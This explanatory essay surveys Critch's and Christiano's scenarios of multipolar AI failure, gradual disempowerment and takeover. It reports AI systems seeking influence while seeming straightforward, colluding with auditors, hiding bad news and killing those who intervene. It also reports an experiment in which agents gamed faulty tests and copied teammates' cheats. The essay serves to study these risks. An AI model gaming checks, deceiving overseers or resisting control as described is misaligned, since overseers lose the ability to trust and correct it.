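# Andrew Critch on how many competing AI systems could destroy humanity, and what cooperation among them changes

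## The ARCHES report: many people delegating to many AI systems

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who became an AI researcher, argues that many AI systems and the people and companies that own them could drive humanity extinct without any single system or person being the cause. Each system might do roughly what its owner asked, and the harm would come from their combined actions as the owners compete.

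*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) told several stories of this kind. They are set in what writers on the future of AI call a multipolar future, where several AI-enabled powers act at once, rather than a unipolar one, where a single power dominates. Critch had laid the groundwork a year earlier in a long report with David Krueger, a machine learning researcher. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined how each of twenty-nine directions of AI research bears on the risk of human extinction. Critch's employer, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, announced the report on 30 May 2020 in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"*. Krueger, now an assistant professor at the University of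 Montreal, has since become a public campaigner on the subject. *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (Vennavally-Rao, September 2026) reported his call for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development.

ARCHES itself is calmer in tone. Critch and Krueger want to give researchers who already worry about extinction some technical ways to think about it. They write that showing extinction is likely is not their main goal, and they do not rank the twenty-nine directions. They chose to focus on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad. For each direction, they describe a scenario in which the research would help, point to existing work, and explain how the same research could do damage.

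### Delegation and the multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people who want something done hand the task to one or more systems. They prefer this word because it emphasizes that people are responsible and does not require deciding whether an AI system has a point of view. They sort cases by the number of humans and the number of systems, always naming the humans first.

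- In single/single delegation, one person or institution hands a task to one AI system.
- In single/multi delegation, one person or institution uses several systems.
- In multi/single delegation, several people or institutions share one system.
- In multi/multi delegation, several people or institutions each rely on systems that also deal with one another.

An institution counts as "single" if it is united enough that an AI system could treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger say that determining when a real company or government meets this standard is an open research question.

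According to Critch and Krueger, most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt with the single/single case. Its central problem is single/single alignment, which means making one AI system do what its own user or owner wants. They accept this as a starting point, because if AI killed everyone, some system would surely have failed to do what people wanted, and getting a machine to do what even one person wants is already hard. But they think stopping there is misleading, because a single/single situation involving a powerful system is unlikely to stay that way.

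They give four pathways out of it. The first two add people who have a say over the system. Outsiders will want to own it or share control of it, since so much depends on what it does. The creators, even if they were united while building it, may also split once they see how much is at stake. They may never have agreed on how to use it, perhaps because they doubted that it would work. More AI systems can also appear, either because the creators sell copies to make money or because rival research groups see what the system can do and build their own.

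Critch and Krueger conclude that soon after one party learns to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, other parties will probably have incentives to seek control of it, replicate it, or both. They call this the multiplicity thesis. These incentives may not prevail. An owner who expected the system to bring lasting dominance might refuse to sell copies and try to stop rivals, which would lead back to a unipolar future. Still, the thesis makes it risky to plan only for that future.

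### Prepotence and the Human Fragility Argument

How powerful would such systems have to be before they threatened everyone? Discussions of extinction by AI often begin with superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Critch and Krueger begin with a different property, which they call prepotence. An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would meet two conditions:

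1. It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
2. No group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them suddenly agreed that it should end.

Changing the character of the transformation does not count as stopping it, so people might still have some influence over a prepotent technology after they can no longer stop it.

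Superintelligence describes what a mind can do across nearly all fields, while prepotence describes a technology's effects on the world. A virus, for example, can kill a large animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, even though it is not more intelligent than the animal. Similarly, an AI technology that replicated and consumed resources too fast for governments to intervene would be prepotent. An AI technology that outdid the world's scientists and engineers at research, or that could talk nations into handing over their resources, might also be prepotent. CHAI therefore described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to come earlier.

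The definition leaves open whether a prepotent technology would be bad for people. Critch and Krueger address this question with their Human Fragility Argument.

The argument in ARCHES starts with what humans need to survive: oxygen in the air, liquid water, a narrow band of temperature and pressure, low radiation, complex digestible food, and an absence of many poisons. Machines need much less, and already operate under the sea, in space and on Mars. A prepotent technology is defined as one that changes the Earth on a global scale and cannot be stopped. Its early effects might be harmless, but many kinds of change, if they keep compounding, eventually violate at least one of the conditions human life depends on. Each particular route to that result is improbable, but there are a great many routes, and one is enough. Critch and Krueger conclude that a prepotent system deployed without any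 effort to make it safe for humans would probably make the Earth unsurvivable, much as a planet picked at random would be, but that coordinated effort would lower the risk.

Critch and Krueger do not say by how much, and give no probability of extinction. They write that the answer depends on how much care the AI research community as a whole takes, and that they had no rigorous theory from which to calculate it. They cite two bodies of work on industrial safety that have opposing implications. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that complex systems with tightly linked parts will fail catastrophically sooner or later. Studies of highly reliable organisations describe hazardous operations that ran for decades without incident.

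The comparison with a random planet is the weakest part of the argument, because companies don't build AI systems at random. They build them for customers, who need a habitable planet. Critch and Krueger partly allow for this by saying that the odds depend on the range of systems people would build, and that safety efforts change that range. But the argument then establishes less than it first seems to. It implies that people have to secure a safe outcome on purpose, and leaves open how hard that would be.

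Critch later estimated, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), that there is about an 85 percent chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI. This includes 35 percentage points for losing control of one of the first systems with general human-level abilities, and 50 for a slower process in which people gradually cede the Earth to such systems. These figures are a personal forecast, and Critch does not derive them from the Human Fragility Argument.

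### How an economy could become the danger

Critch and Krueger define a prepotent AI system as misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. To classify the ways such a system could come to be deployed, they first ask whether one development team was mainly responsible for the technology. If so, they ask further questions about that team, such as whether it recognised the danger and whether it meant to deploy the system. If not, they classify the deployment as Type 1a, uncoordinated development.

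In their example, Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages an online service for machine learning but is not prepotent, because it lacks some key ability. At about the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm as open source. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Neither group built the resulting system, and since neither knew it was coming, neither tried to make it safe. Even if some people in both groups had seen the danger, each group might have had good commercial reasons to carry on. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that go on emitting carbon for the sake of their own economies, and they warn of a build-up of "AI pollution". Critch and Russell (2023) keep the category in *TASRA*, a later classification of society-wide harms from AI. They also begin by asking whether any unified group is accountable, and their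 Type 1 is "diffusion of responsibility".

Type 2b, the economic displacement of humans, is a social condition that makes an event like this more likely. It begins with the familiar replacement of workers by machines. If that goes far enough, most trade and even most consumption takes place between machines. Critch and Krueger call this bleak but not yet a threat to survival.

The threat appears when autonomous corporations outcompete and replace human institutions. Idealists might set up the first of them to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more transparent or efficient. Others might later take up mining, oil drilling and forestry, and sell raw materials to the rest. Eventually a group of these corporations might be able to sustain and expand an economy without humans. People would then have nothing to offer that the corporations need, so most people would have no bargaining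 power over what the corporations do, even to secure humanity's survival.

Here the displacement of workers becomes a Type 1a risk. Critch and Krueger define an AI system broadly, as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate and whether or not their makers did. A whole economy of machines can therefore count as one system, and as a prepotent one. They also count it as a deployment when a technology already in use becomes prepotent, so no separate launch is needed. Nobody decided to deploy the machine economy as a whole, and nobody is in charge of its safety. The Human Fragility Argument implies that its use of resources and its waste would endanger people by default, unless its leading corporations coordinated to provide people with something like welfare and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to what people produce.

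This argument does little to show that people who lose the power to trade also lose the power to stop the AI systems. Governments have laws, police and armies as well as money, and a state could in principle seize a factory that has no use for its citizens. Critch and Krueger say only that the loss of leverage "could" amount to prepotence. Critch tries to fill this gap with his 2021 Production Web scenario, in which automated companies trade among themselves until they no longer need people.

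The slow route has also become more central to Critch's thinking. It makes up the larger share of the 2024 forecast, where Critch adds a human cause that is missing from the account of Type 2b. Critch thinks perhaps 1 to 10 percent of people would knowingly tolerate an economy that is replacing humanity, and would gain power from it until it replaced them too.

### Whether people would coordinate in time

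All this assumes that people fail to act together. Critch and Krueger present an optimistic and a pessimistic view of whether people would succeed in doing so, and do not choose between them.

On the optimistic view, if powerful AI systems each served their own owner, the owners would use ordinary politics, law and diplomacy to keep the combination safe. Researchers would have no pressing need to work out technical methods for multi/multi delegation beforehand. The main evidence is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments signed it in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. Critch and Krueger also mention the internet's technical standards, which a community of engineers with no formal hierarchy worked out by rough consensus.

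The pessimistic view is that people would struggle to coordinate without technical preparation. The evidence for it includes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms run by competing firms interacted and the American stock market fell suddenly and sharply. AI systems with a much wider range of action could interact in ways that are harder to foresee and do more damage. Critch and Krueger also cite the First World War, in which generals had machine guns and mustard gas before they had tactics to suit them. They ask the reader to imagine that, ten years from now, half of humanity could think a thousand times faster. Diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

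The two main examples illustrate different problems. With CFCs, scientists had already identified the harm, and governments had years to negotiate. In the flash crash, the interaction among trading programs was itself the problem, and it was over before anyone could negotiate. Fourteen years is quick for a treaty, but there might be less time in an economy run by software. Still, one brief stock market crash is weak evidence about whether humanity will survive.

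Critch and Krueger conclude that it is wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. They present this precautionary view as a value judgement rather than a prediction, and write that pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent the outcome they predict.

But foresight alone may not be enough, as the Prisoner's Dilemma from game theory shows. In it, each of two parties does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose two rival companies have handed their management to AI systems. Each can keep human check-ins, where the system stops and consults the board, or drop them to move faster. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the companies, with Company A's payoff first.

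| | Company B keeps check-ins | Company B drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Company A keeps check-ins | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Company A drops check-ins | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its check-ins, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 5 by dropping them. If B drops its check-ins, A gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by dropping them. Dropping is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for B. So both drop their check-ins and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Neither company has to misunderstand the situation or wish the other harm, and each AI system may be doing what its board told it to do.

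Real companies face this choice more than once, which can change the result. The mathematician John Nash noticed in the early 1950s that cooperation can be stable when the game has no fixed end. Suppose each company keeps its check-ins until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. The first company to drop them gets 5 points instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Keeping the check-ins is then at least as good as dropping them if the chance of another round is always one half or more. For this to work, each company must be able to see what the other has done and must still be in business to respond. If a single round at a disadvantage is enough to ruin the slower company, the threat of retaliation does little to deter the other.

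The table also leaves out effects on everyone outside the two companies. Economists call such effects externalities, and in a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch named them as the most likely source of existential risk. His reason was that many AI systems and their owners compete, and the industry's own incentives don't make them account for the danger to everyone else.

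## The Production Web: an economy of automated companies that stops needing people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes competition of this kind across a whole economy. Critch calls the story the Production Web and tells it four times, with different details but the same ending. The story expands on the risk that ARCHES listed as Type 2b, the economic displacement of humans.

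### From management software to extinction

Version 1a begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, programs that read a company's cash flow, workflows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct staff and even settle disputes without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies face strong pressure to automate much of their decision-making, because those that don't fall behind.

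The most automated companies respond faster and can handle more deals at once. Trade grows among automated companies in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and manufacturing, where robots can build almost anything. Together these companies can keep operating without input from any others. One of them then develops software that does engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

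At first people benefit because goods and services are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace the transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. The courts are little help because they judge competition cases by whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting more for less.

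Each company aims, loosely speaking, to maximise production in its industry. Its actual goals are encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned for productive business early in the boom. By the time people agree that these goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are everywhere, well defended and supplying people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies, which no longer have to please anyone, gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't, until no humans are left.

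### The same ending by other routes

In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. The new software writes code from plain-language instructions, and some companies use it to build programs that negotiate deals. A company already inside the web later produces management software.

In Version 1c, banks and governments respond more competently. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of transactions. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how their goals will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then either relax theirs or lose importance. When some citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

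Version 1d happens much faster. A company releases free bargaining software, which developers use to set up decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that look for profitable deals, arrange them by email and take a cut in digital currency. Five DAOs exist after thirty days, and by day 150, DAOs do business with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information in ways that make companies readier to deal with them. One DAO wins over the public by giving away houses, 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. In the second year, three DAOs begin covering the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become about 60 million within ten days.

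### What the versions have in common

Critch calls what lies behind all these stories a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. This is a process among many agents that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. An everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the route and those at the back follow, but different people may be at the front at different times.

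Critch says that on the walk, it may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by persuading that friend to leave the group. Likewise, he argues, fixing or shutting down one AI company might not stop the Production Web, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies operate.

A robust process probably has a control loop, which is feedback that returns it to its course after a disturbance, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In the Production Web, the control loop is competitive pressure, which favours faster producers and removes slower ones. It makes no difference whether companies automate management or engineering first, because a company that leaves either job to people will be slower than one that automates both. Critch warns against thinking of the process itself as an agent, and adds that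 some RAAPs are good. Critch endorses one proposed by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, in which market-like competition would supply regulation so that the rules can keep pace with the technology.

The walkers in the restaurant example all want to reach the restaurant, but no company in the Production Web has to want the final result. The threat of losing business keeps each company working toward it, so the argument depends on how strong competition is. The four versions can't show how strong it is, because Critch wrote them all to end the same way.

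Critch thinks that if one of these stories came true, it would have two compatible explanations. An agent-focused explanation is that many agents each played a significant part in destroying humanity, and none was mainly responsible. An agent-agnostic explanation is that pressure to increase production caused humans to gradually lose control of the world and then die out. Critch compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology as descriptions of the human body.

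One possible remedy, based on the agent-focused explanation, is to make sure that all the agents strongly prefer not to push people aside or kill them. Another, based on the agent-agnostic explanation, is to lower competitive pressure to a tolerable level and give companies more cooperative ways to deal with one another. Critch considers both valuable and "arguably necessary", but doesn't say what level of pressure would be tolerable in any given industry.

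The two rival companies from the Prisoner's Dilemma show why good preferences may not be enough. Even if Company A's board cares about safety and always keeps its human check-ins, Company B can drop its own and collect 5 points, while A gets 0. If a regulator fines any company that drops its check-ins the equivalent of 3 points, dropping them brings 2 points instead of 5 when the other company keeps its own, and −2 instead of 1 when the other drops them. Keeping them still brings 3 or 0, respectively, so both companies keep them, whatever their boards care about. But the fine works only if the regulator can see what both companies are doing and make both pay, which regulators can't do in version 1c.

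### Are real markets this ruthless?

A reader who called Critch's post one of the most important ever written on the subject objected that almost all its scenarios assume much of the economy can and does make whatever change is most efficient. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes turn against a company's practices. Governments also protect favoured industries and restrict technologies that voters dislike. The reader thought more work on the scenarios could resolve most of these problems.

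Version 1c already deals with some of them. Governments push back but fail, because each country gains by being more lenient than the others. Customers have little reason to rebel while everything is cheap. The story also doesn't depend on every company being efficient. A badly run hotel chain could survive for decades alongside automated mines, builders and power companies, as long as those companies could supply one another.

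But governments have a lot of control over mining, construction and power. Mines need permits, and power stations need land and grid connections. Critch doesn't say how much faster an automated company would have to be to overcome such obstacles, or why the largest economies couldn't agree on common rules and shut lenient countries out of their markets. If the speed advantage were small, people might have decades to notice the danger and respond. Version 1c describes a way regulation could fail, but gives little reason to think it probably would.

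### An experiment on whether agents follow the group

Critch's argument also assumes that a group process can override what its members tend to do. Some experimental evidence on this comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents at Harvard Business School. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

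Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code that showed whether an automatic check had accepted each submission. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work, though all were running the same model under the same rule. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

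Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share ended at only 12 percent. On another problem, no agent copied the cheat, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

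These results support Critch's view that testing AI systems one at a time can miss how they behave together. They also show how much the rules of interaction can matter. Of 68 agents working alone whose instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents in teams with an empty record whose instructions left out that sentence, 4 cheated. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which changes the process rather than the agents.

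But individual dispositions mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. That result is encouraging for the agent-focused remedy. However, Vaid notes that in another team's study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The experiments can't show whether an economy would behave like the Production Web. The agents didn't trade, and cheating spread by imitation, whereas in Critch's story the slower companies disappear. An agent that refused to cheat didn't go out of business, so Claude could stay honest when a company losing its customers might not. Most of the experiments also used many copies of a single model, which are probably more alike than rival companies would be.

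### People who would accept being replaced

Critch returned to the Production Web in an October 2024 post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. It describes "industrial dehumanization", in which a machine economy grows while the human economy shrinks. People eventually die from pollution, a lack of resources, war or a combination of these. Critch gives this route to extinction a 50% probability, with 40 of those percentage points falling between 2030 and 2040 and the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

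The 2024 forecast, unlike the 2021 stories, depends on the minority who would tolerate this outcome. Critch calls their attitude successionism, which means accepting that machines will succeed humanity as a species and that people will die out within our lifetimes. After talking with hundreds of colleagues, Critch thinks that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 percent, feel okay about causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals.

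If so, AI systems that obey their owners could still be dangerous, because some of the owners wouldn't mind if humanity died out. But this makes the process less agent-agnostic than in Critch's 2021 account, since it now matters who the owners are. The evidence is also thin, because Critch's figures come from personal conversations, and someone who says that humanity deserves to be replaced may never act on it. One commenter observed that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. If that is right, the harder problem may be getting them to agree that the danger is real and on what to do about it.

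Critch's remedy is to protect industries that serve humans rather than machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. Businesses in these industries have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and well, and could lobby for laws that do so. Critch chose to work in healthcare technology partly for this reason. A commenter asked how people could keep such influence without the economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that humans must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. He wants to use human-serving industries to keep that power, which will work only if those industries get a large enough share of the gains from AI while people still have some influence.

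### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to governments and culture. Krueger is a co-author, and the paper cites ARCHES and Critch's 2024 post.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 percent, so the economy depends on people both as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies need living followers, which limits the damage they can do. If AI systems could fill all these roles, these constraints would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the governments that might result to oil states, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them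 much.

This helps explain why a government with an army might fail to stop the Production Web. If taxes on AI companies fund the state, and AI systems do its policing and administration, it has less reason to side with its citizens against those companies. Using one institution to correct another can also backfire. If the state pays people an income to replace their wages, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes or work. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up essay, similarly argues that states can regulate economies, but that relying on them to do so puts more strain on the state just as it is coming to need people less.

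On this account, people could lose control without a self-sufficient web of companies or any sudden advance in AI. They might stay rich but lose their influence, or machines might outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopted them could fall behind, much as in version 1c.

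Critics doubt that people would lose this much power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that elections could continue while having less and less effect. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that their paper contains no real argument that AI systems would collude against humans, and that American and Chinese systems seem unlikely to collude much with each other. But their paper describes companies and governments each following their own incentives, and doesn't rely on collusion.

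*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a stronger reply. Once people no longer earn wages, and if AI systems don't earn them either, all income goes to the people who own capital. Competition might lead owners to let AI run their businesses without supervision, but it gives them no reason to give the businesses away. So a few people would probably become extremely powerful while most lose their influence.

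For everyone to lose power, even the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would have to lose it. There may be only dozens of them, and if their AI systems are honest, they will know what is coming. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The essay's author guesses that, if researchers have solved alignment, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

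This considerably weakens the case for extinction, although it is little comfort to anyone outside the small group. It also depends on the people in the group managing to cooperate. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors doubts that even perfectly loyal AI representatives would guarantee cooperation. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might rush to commit themselves first and so prevent a settlement. The author isn't certain which is more likely, and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

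The reply is also much weaker if the AI systems don't really serve their owners. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) contains a formal argument that the gains from trade with humans fall to zero as AI stops depending on them. An AI that also didn't care about people could outbid them for land, energy and materials. People would then need laws that still bound the AI after they had lost their leverage. Critch and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagree about whether the AI systems in the Production Web have stopped serving their owners.

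## Christiano's 2019 account, and whether the Production Web is a failure of alignment

Two years before Critch's post, Christiano published *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), which describes a gradual AI failure in two parts. He doubts that disaster will come in the familiar way, from one powerful, malicious system that surprises its makers and overpowers everyone. Both parts of his account assume that researchers haven't solved what he calls intent alignment, which is close to what ARCHES calls single/single alignment.

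### Measurable goals and influence-seeking systems

The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because there is no quick way to test whether the help worked. Machine learning is a powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expects it to help much more with goals that are easy to measure than with goals that are hard to measure.

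In the failure Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people will give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they care about, and over time the systems will improve those measures without achieving what people want. Companies will make profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police will reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors will try to use their wealth to change the world, but their AI advisers will only convince them that they have. For a while people will notice such failures and improve the measures, but eventually the systems will become too complicated for people to correct through their own reasoning. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

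The second part is about how training might produce systems that seek influence. Developers search through a huge number of possible behaviors and keep those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well if it understood that good scores lead to influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and few goals match what its developers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so they might acquire roughly the right goals before they are clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

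Testing may not remove AI systems that seek power. If developers give more power to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to get it. The systems would do useful work until society depended on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed together. After that, they would have more to gain by seizing what they could than by continuing to behave. A war or a serious cyberattack might set off the first failures, which would set off others. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", though he adds that it could happen quietly, with generals giving an order one day and finding it ignored.

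Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied advanced AI, complained in a comment that this way of writing leads readers to think no robot armies are involved. By that stage, he wrote, any army worth having would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have military forces that people couldn't defeat.

### Similar events with a different diagnosis

Critch and Christiano describe much the same world. In both accounts, countries that try to slow down fall behind. The two also differ little over the number of actors. Christiano writes that influence-seeking could arise inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents, and that if progress were very fast, the same problems would occur within a single laboratory.

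Critch and Christiano disagree about the cause. Critch thinks competition drives out the companies that keep people in charge, whichever companies those are. Christiano thinks training has produced systems that pursue the wrong things, and that competition mainly explains why people keep using them. So Christiano would put more effort into alignment, while Critch thinks companies and countries also need better ways to reach agreements and keep to them.

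A week after Critch published his post, Christiano replied with a second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), and noted that it resembled Critch's in many ways. Outer alignment concerns whether the measure that developers train a system on captures what they want. In this story the measure fails to do so, even though people work hard to improve it.

AI systems run factories, construction and finance, and soon the factories mostly make parts for other factories. People can no longer tell whether a design or an investment is sensible, so they judge by results. In some early failures, an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the reports from it still look good. Developers respond by penalising any fraud that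 people later discover and adding more cameras and auditors.

This works for years. Governments agree on treaties, and regulators find a way to trace drone attacks to those responsible. But people understand less and less of the machinery that protects them, and can find out whether a factory is making household goods or weapons only by asking another AI system. All these systems have learned to prevent reports of trouble. In the end they take over the sensors and data centres, feed themselves good news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

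This is awkward for Critch, because people in the story cooperate rather well and lose control anyway. Better treaties wouldn't have helped them once they could no longer check what the treaties did. But competition still matters earlier in the story, when Americans understand enough to shut everything down but don't, because stopping without China would make them militarily irrelevant. A reader of both stories suggested that removing either the alignment failure or the coordination failure would make the stories much less plausible, and Critch agreed.

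Christiano doesn't present the story as his main forecast. He says that in it, alignment is harder and society more competent than he expects. His talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* contains a more general version of the worry, that the most likely dangers arise in a world where very few humans understand the most important domains.

### Why would an aligned company abandon its shareholders?

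In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano asked why any company in the Production Web would try to maximise production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate fully, trade with the others and produce about as efficiently as they do. Competition explains why it would produce and save a lot, but not what it would do with the proceeds. If food and oxygen were running out, the shareholders would want food and oxygen, and their AI systems should work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories. Long before that, an aligned chief executive would surely tell the board what was happening.

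Another commenter pointed out that companies already aim to raise their share price, which is different from benefiting their shareholders. A company can raise its share price by poisoning its own shareholders. This partly fills the gap, because if each company causes only a little of the damage, its shareholders gain little by making it stop while the others continue.

Critch's answer focused on the companies' boards, which are in the same position as the two companies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each board drops its check-ins with the automated chief executive to keep pace, though all of them wish the others would stop doing so. The system may warn that without check-ins its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. The company serves people less and less, even though the AI system has followed instructions throughout.

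Critch added that he treats alignment as a matter of degree, while Christiano seemed to treat it as something a system either has or lacks. Numbers very close to 1 can be misleading. If each decision independently has a 0.9999 chance of being right, the chance that a million decisions are all right is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But a perfect record matters only if a single mistake is fatal. A company with this error rate would make about 100 mistakes in a million decisions, and companies often recover from mistakes. The mistakes are more worrying if they add up or if nobody is checking for them.

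Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but thought these systems had very little of it. In his view, they could do much better for their owners, know this, and don't care. He wrote that a system is a "paradigm example of being misaligned" if it keeps its owner content with each decision while drifting further from what the owner really wants, or if it takes someone's property and won't return it when asked.

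A third commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were imagining check-ins that took different amounts of work. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the system would start out only slightly misaligned, as Critch thinks. Christiano's description would fit better if each check-in took a large fraction of the effort spent training the system.

Christiano has the stronger argument, given the story as Critch wrote it. The companies in the story have opaque objectives left over from training, and people can't shut them down even after everyone agrees that they should be shut down. Critch accepted the word "misaligned" for those objectives, although he would have said "imperfectly aligned". But he can still say that the boards' choices made things worse. A company with a slightly flawed system might have kept it under control by continuing to check it, but competition gave the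 company a reason to stop checking.

This affected what each man thought new researchers should do. Critch expected technology companies to work on alignment anyway, because they want their products to do what they ask. He therefore thought an extra researcher would do more good by studying how AI-run companies and countries could bargain, though he wasn't asking Christiano to change fields. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet, that a field is hard to expand quickly, and that progress in AI might leave little time. He also doubted that commercial pressure would be enough, since customers may be satisfied with a misaligned system that appears to do a good job.

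### How much faster is a company that ignores people?

Critch agreed that keeping humans alive would take very few resources in the long run. But he thought that early on, companies or societies that cared only about power could quickly outgrow those that cared about anything else. Christiano thought the power-seeking ones would win "very, very slowly". He gave the example of someone who reinvests 95 percent of their income and spends the rest on human needs, while the average saver reinvests 99 percent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half.

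The loss is somewhat smaller if everyone reinvests continuously at the same rate of return. Growth rates are then proportional to savings rates, so the person's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power of 95/99, or about 6,900, which leaves 0.69 of the original share. A company that grows at half its rivals' rate loses far more. By the time its rivals have grown by a factor of 10,000, it has grown by the square root of that, or 100.

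| Growth rate compared with the average | Growth while the economy grows 10,000 times | Fraction of original share left |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (saving 95% against 99%) | about 6,900 times | 0.69 |
| 90% | about 4,000 times | 0.40 |
| 50% | 100 times | 0.01 |
| 25% | 10 times | 0.001 |

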